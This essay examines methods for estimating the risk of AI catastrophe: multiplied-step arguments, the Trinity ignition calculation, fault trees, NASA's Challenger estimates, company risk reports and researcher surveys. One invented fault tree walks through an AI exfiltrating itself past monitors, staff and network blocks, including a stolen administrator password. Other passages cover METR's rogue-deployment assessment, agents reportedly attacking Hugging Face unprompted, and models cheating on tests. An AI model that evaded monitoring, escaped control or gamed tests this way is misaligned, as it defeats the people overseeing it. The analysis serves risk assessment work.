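Both methods use the same arithmetic. If any one of Carlsmith's steps doesn't happen, humanity survives. In an appendix, he restates his argument as a list of these ways to survive, with probabilities of 35, 20, 60, 35, 60 and 5 percent. Someone whose estimates are consistent gets a 5 percent chance of catastrophe with either method.

But people tend to doubt whatever claim they are asked to believe. A skeptic who gives 30 percent to any speculative claim about the future would, using Carlsmith's six steps, put the risk at 0.3 to the sixth power, or 0.07 percent. The same skeptic would give each of the four survival stories a 70 percent chance of failing, which puts the risk at 0.7 to the fourth power, or 24 percent. Kate Vredenburgh observes in a commentary that people debating the risk usually assume humanity survives and ask what could go wrong, whereas Cappelen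 and colleagues assume it is destroyed and ask what could prevent that. They chose this approach partly to make skeptics explain how humanity will survive.

Omissions from the lists also widen the gap between the totals. Carlsmith calls his figure a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. Leaving out a survival story makes the estimated risk too high. If the moderate optimist added a fifth story with a 50 percent chance, the risk would fall from 6.25 to 3.1 percent.

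The estimates also cover different periods. Carlsmith's estimate ends at 2070, but Cappelen and colleagues stress in their replies to critics that they are considering thousands of years. A safeguard with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing disastrously each year has about a 0.4 percent chance of doing so by 2070, and a 26 percent chance over 3,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues' totals therefore shouldn't be averaged with estimates for this century.

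### How multiplying can mislead

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies out to 1.6 percent. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky uses this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* to explain how people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into stages.

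The number of steps affects the total more than it should. Six steps at 80 percent each multiply to 26 percent, and ten multiply to 11 percent. Splitting a step in two should leave the total unchanged, so a step with a 50 percent chance should become two of about 71 percent each. But people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent. If they give each new step 50 percent, the total falls by half. A skeptic who wants a low number therefore has a reason to keep adding steps.

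People also judge later steps as if they had learned nothing from the earlier ones. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets implied 74 percent. A candidate who keeps winning is probably stronger than forecasters thought, but this is hard to take into account while the wins are still hypothetical.

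The error is largest when the same unknown fact affects several steps. Suppose two steps either both have a probability of 0.9 or both have a probability of 0.1, and each case is equally likely. Each step on its own has a 50 percent chance, so multiplying gives 25 percent. The correct answer is

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 2 = 41 percent

With six such steps, the correct answer is 27 percent instead of 1.6.

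The difficulty of aligning AI could play this role in Carlsmith's argument. Suppose steps 3, 4 and 5 have probabilities of 70, 90 and 70 percent if alignment is hard, and 10, 40 and 10 percent if it is easy. If the two cases are equally likely, the averages are Carlsmith's figures of 40, 65 and 40 percent. But each of these steps that happens makes it more likely that alignment is hard, so the correct conditional probabilities for steps 4 and 5 are 84 and 66 percent. The total is then 11 percent instead of 5.1. Carlsmith meant his figures to be conditional, so he made this error only if he adjusted them too little, which he names as a danger.

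It is safer to calculate the total separately for each case and then average. A race is another fact that affects several steps at once, and calculating the total separately with and without a race also gives the probability of catastrophe given a race.

Another common mistake is to leave out alternative routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his steps, but he excludes other dangers, such as people using AI to do harm. If three independent routes each had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 14 percent. Adding routes can also inflate the estimate, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns. Someone who lists ten independent routes and won't go below 5 percent for any of them will get a total of at least 40 percent.

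### Whether it is a fallacy

Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning and advises others not to. His harshest criticism was of Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance of success for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) defended the estimate, saying that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy.

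He was right to ask for more cases. If a forecaster's 2 percent estimates are accurate, about one in fifty of those events will still happen, so Trump's nomination proves little by itself. But a reader pointed out how hard it is to condition each step on the earlier ones. If everything went well for frozen people for many decades, that would probably be because cryonics had become popular and successful, which would also make revival more likely. Someone judging dozens of steps one at a time could easily miss such connections.

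Carlsmith replies that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. Guessing the final probability directly can hide how many things have to go wrong, and some events do need many conditions. As a check, he shortened his argument to three steps with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which give 4.6 percent. This is close to his six-step estimate, which is mildly reassuring, though he admits he was already used to thinking in six steps. A check by someone who had never seen the six-step version would be stronger evidence.

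### Averaging many answers

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates ran Carlsmith's model with a range of survey-based probabilities for each step, which produced a range of overall probabilities. Bates gives a headline estimate of 1.6 percent and concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. However, the ordinary average of the overall probabilities is 9.65 percent, because a minority of them are very high.

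Bates reached the lower figure by averaging odds geometrically, which gives more weight to small probabilities. One reader of *Dissolving AI Risk* tested this with a bet. Suppose your chance of winning is either 1 percent or 49 percent, and you think the two equally likely. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The ordinary average is 25 percent, so you should expect to gain $5. The geometric method gives 9 percent, which would lead you to turn down a good bet.

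The ordinary average is correct for one person's degree of belief, as the betting test defines it, although geometric averaging can be sensible for combining different experts' opinions. The estimate from this model should therefore be 9.65 percent, even though most of the totals are lower.

### A ten-step forecast three years later

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* in an essay contest on AI held by the foundation Open Philanthropy. They multiplied ten probabilities and got 0.4 percent. They defined transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour and is already in use on a large scale. They were forecasting a technology rather than a catastrophe, but events have since tested some of their steps. The last column below is an invented revision of their estimates.

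| Step | 2023 estimate | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 90% |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% | 80% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 80% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 90% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 70% |
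| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 90% |
| No derailment by a depression | 95% | 95% |
| **Total** | **0.4%** | **11.7%** |

The evidence is strongest on running costs, the step they considered least likely. They expected computer hardware to become at most about 100 times more efficient within 15 years. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 169-fold in two years. Much of that fall comes from better software, and reaching a benchmark score is not the same as doing a day's work, so the step isn't complete, but their 16 percent estimate for it now looks much too low.

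Chip production has also grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. As for algorithms, AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited self-driving cars as a sign that the last difficult cases can hold AI back for decades. Waymo has since extended its driverless taxi service to several American cities, though that doesn't show that its system is as cheap as a human driver.

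The evidence on derailment is mixed. War has not cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan, which was one of their main worries. Trump has refused to slow AI down, but the biggest labs have endorsed a slower pace, and Amodei wants laws limiting how fast it advances.

The revision raises their total almost 30-fold, but only to 11.7 percent. They had foreseen the complaint, writing that any framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds." They argued that their steps were general enough to cover many routes and that they had been careful to condition each probability on the earlier steps. For example, they raised the risks of war and regulation because the approach of AGI would alarm governments.

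But their steps share an important unknown, the date when transformative AGI arrives. They allowed for about 20 years of possible wars, pandemics and depressions, but if it arrived in 2033, a war in 2038 could not prevent it. Their five derailment steps multiply to a 38 percent chance of avoiding every derailment. If those risks were spread evenly over the 20 years, the chance of avoiding them all for ten years would be 61 percent, and the revised total would rise from 11.7 to 19 percent. Progress on chips and running costs should therefore raise the probabilities of the later steps as well. The deadline is still 17 years away, so nobody can yet say that the forecast was wrong, although several of its inputs were too low.

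### Working backward from disaster

Another team in the 2023 contest estimated that, given AGI by 2070, the risk of existential catastrophe was 6 percent from loss of control and about 12 percent from all AI-related causes. They began with forecasts from the website Metaculus, which gave a 38 percent chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46 percent chance that AI would be responsible if that happened. Multiplying these gives a 17 percent chance of such a disaster caused by AI. The team divided this by a 65 percent chance of AGI by 2070 to get a 26 percent chance given AGI. They then judged that 22 percent of these disasters would be permanent losses of control and 23 percent would be permanent for other reasons, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI had made worse.

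This approach covers more dangers than Carlsmith's, but it misses any future in which humans permanently lose power without mass deaths. The division also assumes that every AI disaster before 2100 would follow the arrival of AGI by 2070, so the result is too high if some wouldn't.

The team did include competition. They gave a 60 percent chance that a disaster would come amid intense competition, and they thought AI was more likely to be misaligned in that case. But their reasons for the 60 percent are about how likely intense competition is in general. If competition has a 60 percent chance in general and doubles the risk of disaster, its share of the disasters is

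(0.6 × 2) ÷ (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 75 percent

If the probability of competition is 60 percent both overall and among the cases that end in disaster, then competition doesn't change the chance of a disaster, only the kind.

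## Calculating risk as engineers do

Engineers try to calculate or measure probabilities, while Carlsmith and others who break a catastrophe into steps have to rely on judgment for most of theirs. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb made a similar calculation for a risk of human extinction, and some people now want AI companies to do the same.

### The Trinity calculation

In the summer of 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the air. The bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release energy, heat the air nearby and fuse more nitrogen, until the reaction spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss this with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded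 they needed more experiments to rule out such a reaction.

Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, recalled in a 1991 interview that he made a quick calculation and found the danger "incredibly unlikely." The interview appears in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. Emil Konopinski then did a more thorough calculation. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in August 1946, after the Trinity test of the bomb in July 1945.

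They compared how fast burning air produces energy with how fast it loses it. A nuclear fire can spread only if production is faster. Very hot air loses energy mainly as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three men called the ratio of energy lost to energy produced the safety factor. If it is above 1, the fire goes out.

Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed the worst case, in which two nuclei react whenever they touch. Even then, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, whose comments Horgan includes. It got that low only at many tens of billions of degrees. To sustain a reaction, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 meters in radius to roughly that temperature. That would take the energy from splitting every atom in over a thousand metric tons of uranium or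 plutonium, whereas the Trinity bomb split little more than a kilogram.

Later work supported the report's conclusion. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates and found them lower than the report had assumed. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller had another group redo the whole analysis, and the group reached essentially the same conclusion.

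The calculation was possible because physicists already understood how hot gases radiate and how strongly nuclei repel one another. They could use a value for the one important unknown that was certainly too pessimistic and still find a margin of safety. It also helped that nitrogen behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

They were still not certain. The 1946 report ends by calling for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In October 1945, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, in July, than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions in July had depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

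### Three in a million

In a popular version of the story, Compton approved the test because the calculated probability of destroying the world was low enough. This version comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to him. Buck wrote that Compton would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million," and that the calculated figure was slightly less (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

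This is weak evidence, because Buck was paraphrasing a conversation that took place about 14 years after the test, and the 1946 report contains no such probability. Bethe said in 1991 that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's. When another physicist repeated Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He had been more cautious soon after the war, when, Time reported, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely."

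Compton did take the danger seriously. Teller recalled on Web of Stories that Compton treated it as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate laboratory. Compton may also have had some limit in mind, as Buck described. But the physicists calculated a safety margin. To get a probability, someone would have had to estimate the chance that their argument contained a mistake, and there is no sign that anyone did.

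The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth of the probability Buck printed.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark has proposed that AI companies calculate the risk of superintelligence, as physicists did for the Trinity nuclear test. In a 2025 paper, he and three of his students at MIT recommended calculating the "Compton constant," which The Guardian defines as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," Tegmark told the newspaper. He thought that if several companies calculated the number and agreed, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

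Tegmark estimates the probability of losing control after a race to AGI at more than 90 percent. The Guardian reported a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI "would pose an existential threat." That wording omits the race and replaces loss of control with a threat, which people might still contain.

The newspaper also described the figure as the result of calculations like Compton's, but the calculations in the MIT paper are narrower. Tegmark and his students estimated how often a chain of AIs, in which weaker ones supervise stronger ones, would succeed when the last AI was a certain amount more capable than the first supervisor. Their estimates ranged from about 9 to 52 percent, depending on the task.

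Concluding that people would lose control of Earth if the chain failed requires several more assumptions. The tasks must resemble the supervision of a real superintelligence, and the AI must have goals that would lead it to take control once nobody could supervise it. Developers must also have no other safeguard that works, such as limits on what the AI can reach or a way of training it to be trustworthy. Finally, people must be unable to reverse the loss.

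Suppose supervision fails 90 percent of the time, which is close to the result on the worst tasks. Give a failure a 50 percent chance of involving an AI that wants control, and give that AI a 50 percent chance of getting past every other safeguard. The probability of losing control is then

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5 percent

For one such attempt to have a more than 90 percent chance of causing catastrophe, supervision would have to fail more than 90 percent of the time and the other two probabilities would have to be almost 1. On the task with the best results, supervision failed 48 percent of the time, so the chance of catastrophe could not be above 48 percent even if every failure were fatal.

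Other assumptions raise the estimate. Success rates fall further as the gap in ability widens, and a superintelligence might be much further ahead of its supervisors than the AI in these estimates. A race also involves more than one developer. If five developers each ran an independent 22.5 percent risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 1 − 0.775^5, or 72 percent. Someone could therefore reasonably reach Tegmark's figure, but it would depend mostly on assumptions that the paper did not test.

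Tegmark's public argument for those assumptions is an analogy. He told Democracy Now! in July 2026 that everyone, including the winner, will lose a race to superintelligence, because the smarter species tends to dominate. He pointed out that humans run the zoo and other species live in the cages. This is a good reason to doubt that people would stay in charge by default. But the animals had no part in designing humans, whereas developers choose how to train an AI and can test it before they release it. The main dispute is over how much difference that makes, which the analogy can't settle.

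The Trinity physicists could assume a pessimistic value for their unknown quantity and still show that a fire in the atmosphere would go out. Nobody has managed this for AI. If we assume the worst about a superintelligence's goals and abilities, it defeats every safeguard, so that assumption doesn't help us estimate how likely the worst case is. Calculating the Compton constant today would mean choosing values between the best and worst cases, and those choices would still be judgments. It would still be useful for companies to publish their choices, because outsiders could then see and dispute them.

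### Fault trees

Engineers who can't rule out an accident often draw a fault tree. Bell Labs developed the method in the early 1960s to study the launch system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. The analyst puts the accident at the top of a diagram and works down through its possible causes until reaching events whose probabilities someone can measure, such as a valve sticking. An "and" gate means that all the causes below it must happen, so their probabilities multiply. An "or" gate means that one is enough. For independent causes with probabilities *p* and *q*, the "or" gate gives

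1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

As an invented example, suppose an AI inside a company tries to copy itself to an outside computer.

| Event | Cause | Probability per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A. The monitoring program misses the attempt | Basic event | 5% |
| B. Staff ignore the program's alert | Basic event | 10% |
| C. Monitoring fails | A or B | 14.5% |
| D. The network fails to block the copy | Basic event | 2% |
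| E. The copy gets out | C and D | 0.29% |

If each escape attempt had about a 0.3 percent chance of success and the AI made a thousand independent attempts, the chance that at least one copy would get out would be about 95 percent.

The tree also assumes that monitoring and the network fail independently. Suppose that in 1 percent of attempts the AI has stolen an administrator's password and can switch off both. The risk per attempt rises from 0.29 to 1.29 percent, and most of it now comes from the stolen password. Halving the network's chance of failure would reduce the total only to 1.14 percent, while halving the chance of a stolen password would reduce it to 0.79 percent. A company that could make only one of these improvements could choose the right one even if all the numbers were somewhat wrong.

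Engineers call the stolen password a common cause, meaning a single cause that makes several safeguards fail. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the common cause was a tsunami, which disabled nearly all of the reactors' backup generators at once. A race to superintelligence could be a common cause in a fault tree for AI, since it can weaken several safeguards at the same time.

The nuclear industry has the longest experience with such trees, with mixed results. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was better at identifying the main dangers than at estimating their size. It put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In January 1979 the nuclear regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, after reviewers found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted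 down. But the study had pointed out that small leaks and human error were a bigger danger than the huge pipe break that most engineers worried about, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew a fault tree for superintelligence in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2017). They focused on an AI that becomes superintelligent by improving itself, and took the branches from published arguments about how this could go wrong. They also marked the points at which people could intervene, for instance by reviewing research before it goes ahead or confining the AI. They offered the model as a basis for calculating the risk, but did not estimate the overall probability of catastrophe.

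The probabilities in the fault tree would be hard to estimate. Companies can measure some of the lower events with today's AI, such as how often a monitor misses a staged escape attempt, but the results may not apply to a more capable AI. Unlike a faulty valve, an AI trying to escape would look for the route with the weakest safeguards, so a failure rate averaged over many kinds of attempt would be too low.

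### Where the numbers are better

Researchers have made more progress in quantitatively modeling the risk of people misusing AI than the risk of AI escaping control. In December 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI published nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model divides an attack into stages and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

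Human experts, and language models playing the part of experts, estimated what an AI with a given score on tests of hacking ability would let attackers do. A computer then ran each risk model many times, drawing every input from its range of plausible values, to produce a range of possible damage rather than one number. When a new AI gets a higher score, the company can update the estimate without starting again.

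This works fairly well because criminals were attacking computers long before AI could help them. Insurers and police have records of how often attacks happen and what they cost, so the experts only have to judge how AI would change those figures. There are no such records for a permanent loss of control. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) applies methods from nuclear power and aerospace to the wider range of AI risks. Its framework leads assessors systematically through an AI's abilities and the ways each could cause harm. That should help them overlook less, but they still have to judge how likely the worst harms are.

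### Engineers and managers at NASA

An organization that produces such estimates may also want a particular answer. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. He asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. In his appendix to the commission's report, Feynman observed that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

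Challenger was lost on the program's 25th flight. The chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights was 22 percent if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and 0.025 percent if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers did. The accident was almost 900 times as likely on the engineers' figure, so even someone who had strongly trusted the managers should have come to favor the engineers' estimate. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The engineers may also have been too optimistic about the early flights, since a later NASA study estimated their risk at about 1 in 10.

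One safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 24, and then allowed for improvements and extra care. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." They assumed that the shuttle was as reliable as the program needed it to be.

They also misused the idea of a safety factor. Hot gas had burned a third of the way through some of the rubber seals on the booster rockets, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to burn at all, so any burning was a sign of something nobody understood. A failed seal destroyed Challenger. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could calculate what happened as the air got hotter, so their safety factor of 1.6 measured a real margin. AI developers who notice that a model cheats on only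 a few tests, and never badly, are in a position closer to NASA's.

An AI company has more money at stake than NASA's managers did, and in a race it also fears falling behind. It may not always understate the risk, since it can also attract attention and investors by making its product sound dangerously powerful. But when it has to decide whether to release a finished model, a low estimate is more convenient.

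### What the risk reports of 2026 contain

AI companies now publish reports on the risks of their own models, and state most of their conclusions in words rather than numbers. In October 2025 Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from its models sabotaging people's work to be "very low, but not completely negligible." Its February 2026 report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 reached much the same conclusion. The European Union's code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI calls for estimates of the probability and severity of the worst risks, but allows them to be in words.

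"Very low" could mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in 100,000 to another. Two groups at NASA disagreed by that much, and the disagreement would have gone unnoticed if both had written "very low."

A report on one model doesn't cover the danger from the models that a race will produce next. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10 percent includes AI that developers will build over the next ten years, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's reports.

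In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), the outside evaluator METR set a goal of regularly assessing whether leading AI companies together pose a significant near-term risk of losing control of AI. METR also reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. The first result of this effort to assess the industry was a pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI.

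METR studied the chance of a "rogue deployment," in which a group of AI agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

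Means, motive and opportunity work like the inputs to an "and" gate, so METR could have assigned each a probability. If "plausibly" means 30 percent for each, given the ones before, the product is about 3 percent, while at 70 percent it is about 34 percent. Both are fair readings of the word, and METR gave no figure that would let a reader choose between them.

METR's caution is understandable, because it had no data from which to calculate a frequency, and people would have repeated a made-up percentage much more widely than the evidence behind it. But a conclusion stated in words rather than numbers is hard to check afterward. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face later in the year without anyone asking them to, which fits METR's warning, but the word "plausibly" would also have been consistent with no such attack.

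METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the pilot the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far. The pilot was more independent than earlier assessments because the companies had no right to approve the published report. But METR disclosed limits to that independence. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave without any public notice. Companies could have that information removed or made anonymous, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

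METR said that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and some of its decisions along the way. One reader replied that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. NASA's engineers had a similar difficulty because they worked for the managers whose estimate they disputed. It took an accident and a presidential commission to bring the engineers' figure to public attention.

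## Asking AI researchers

Unlike METR, which put its conclusions in words, surveys ask many people who work on AI for a numerical estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. The answers are still degrees of belief, but everyone gets the same question, and respondents include researchers who never talk to journalists. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts, who put the chance that machines able to do most human jobs would turn out badly for humanity at about one in three. More recent surveys have asked specifically about extinction.

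### The survey behind the 5 percent

The figure people quote most often comes from a survey that *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports. In October 2023, the researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The 2,778 people who took part, 15 percent of those contacted, each received $50.

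The survey asked about half of the researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The median of their 1,321 answers was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated from the same data that the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

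This general question has no deadline or condition, and it combines extinction with disempowerment. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability was for literal extinction, and some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, newspapers still reported in January 2024 that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

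The other respondents got one of two variations on the general question. Everybody also answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence," meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day, then divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was the example given for the worst outcome.

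| Event | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence, once it exists, turns out extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

### Why the mean is three times the median

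An answer can be at most 5 points below the median of 5 percent, but it can be 95 points above it. A few very high answers therefore pull the mean up. Ten imaginary researchers could produce almost the same result as the survey by giving these answers, in percent:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

The median is 5 percent and the mean is 16.3 percent. The two highest estimates account for nearly three quarters of the mean. If the person who said 80 percent had said 10, the mean would fall to 9.3 percent and the median wouldn't change.

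The median better describes a typical researcher, and a few careless answers hardly affect it. The mean is the right figure for someone who thinks every respondent is equally likely to have the correct view. But it gives extreme answers full weight, and some people answered exactly 0 or 100 percent, which is hard to justify for an event with no recorded precedent. Taking the geometric mean of the odds doesn't solve this, because a single answer of 0 percent makes the result zero.

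Quoting only the mean, about one in six, overstates the typical researcher's estimate, since more than half gave less than 10 percent. But the median alone leaves out a large minority who see a much greater danger.

### What the wording changes

Loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause. Yet the median answer was 10 percent for the question about loss of control and 5 percent for the general question. No respondent contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions, but the organizers had assigned people to the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views.

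The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Of the respondents, 51 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent for loss of control, and 47 percent did so for the general question. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Respondents tended to give round numbers, so the median jumped from 5 percent to 10 percent when the share giving at least 10 percent passed one half.

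The answers to the general question and the question about high-level machine intelligence are more clearly inconsistent. The second question assumes the most powerful AI has arrived, and it covers extremely bad outcomes of every kind. Unless people think weaker AI is more dangerous, they should give these outcomes a probability at least as high as their answer to the general question. But the mean was only 9 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the general question. The format is a likely reason, because people who have to divide 100 percent among five outcomes tend to give something to each, and a high figure for one leaves less for the rest. The format alone may therefore have changed the mean by a factor of almost two.

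Answers about dates depended even more on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year in which machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task, and asked others for the probability that this would happen by certain years. The 50 percent date was 17 years away with the first question and 34 years away with the second. When they asked about every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

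They also cite an experiment on members of the public, in which researchers told college graduates about some very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for the risk of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X." The answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who got an ordinary question. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one such result. It adds that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject don't give lower figures, even though they have probably seen other examples of tiny risks. Those are reasons to doubt that the effect would be nearly as large among AI researchers. The next survey could test this by showing the examples to a random half of its sample.

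Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective," and he objected to having to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. But the general question doesn't include that assumption, and the question that does produced the lowest mean. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, partly because the survey didn't explain how AI would cause extinction. But answers were slightly higher when the question named a mechanism, loss of control.

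### Who chooses to answer

About 85 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted did not respond, and those who did may have been unusually worried. A fairly small difference in response rates would affect the median. On the question that everyone received, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5 percent or more. Suppose that only half of all researchers hold this view, and that 17.4 percent of them responded, compared with 12.6 percent of the others. The survey would still have found 58 percent, with the same overall response rate of 15 percent. If the gap were any wider, the true median would be below 5 percent.

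Only a far bigger difference in response rates would mean that such worries are rare. Even if researchers who hold this view were three times as likely to respond as those who don't, nearly a third of all researchers would hold it.

AI Impacts has some evidence that the difference is small. Only 10 percent of respondents had taken a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who had given the subject little or no thought are unlikely to have joined the survey because of it, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent. Few people quit when they reached the alarming questions, since 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey.

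Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as researchers in general, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were also less likely to respond. Their median estimate of the risk was higher, so their lower response rate would make the survey's result too low.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. That is plausible, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

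### Greatest worry and probability

A larger survey seems to give very different results. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyzes 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability. Only 3 percent named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent, ahead of misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

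O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. They criticize the earlier survey for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future and for leaving no room for other ideas about risk.

Asking researchers to name their greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone might give extinction a 10 percent chance and misinformation a 100 percent chance, and sensibly name misinformation as the greater worry. Alignment and control, which includes the most commonly discussed route to an existential catastrophe, accounted for 4 percent of answers. Some of the people who named malicious use may have been thinking of engineered plagues.

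The two surveys found similar priorities among AI researchers. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various dangers deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked lower. Most AI researchers in 2023 and 2024 were therefore not preoccupied with extinction, even though about half of them gave it at least a 5 percent chance when asked.

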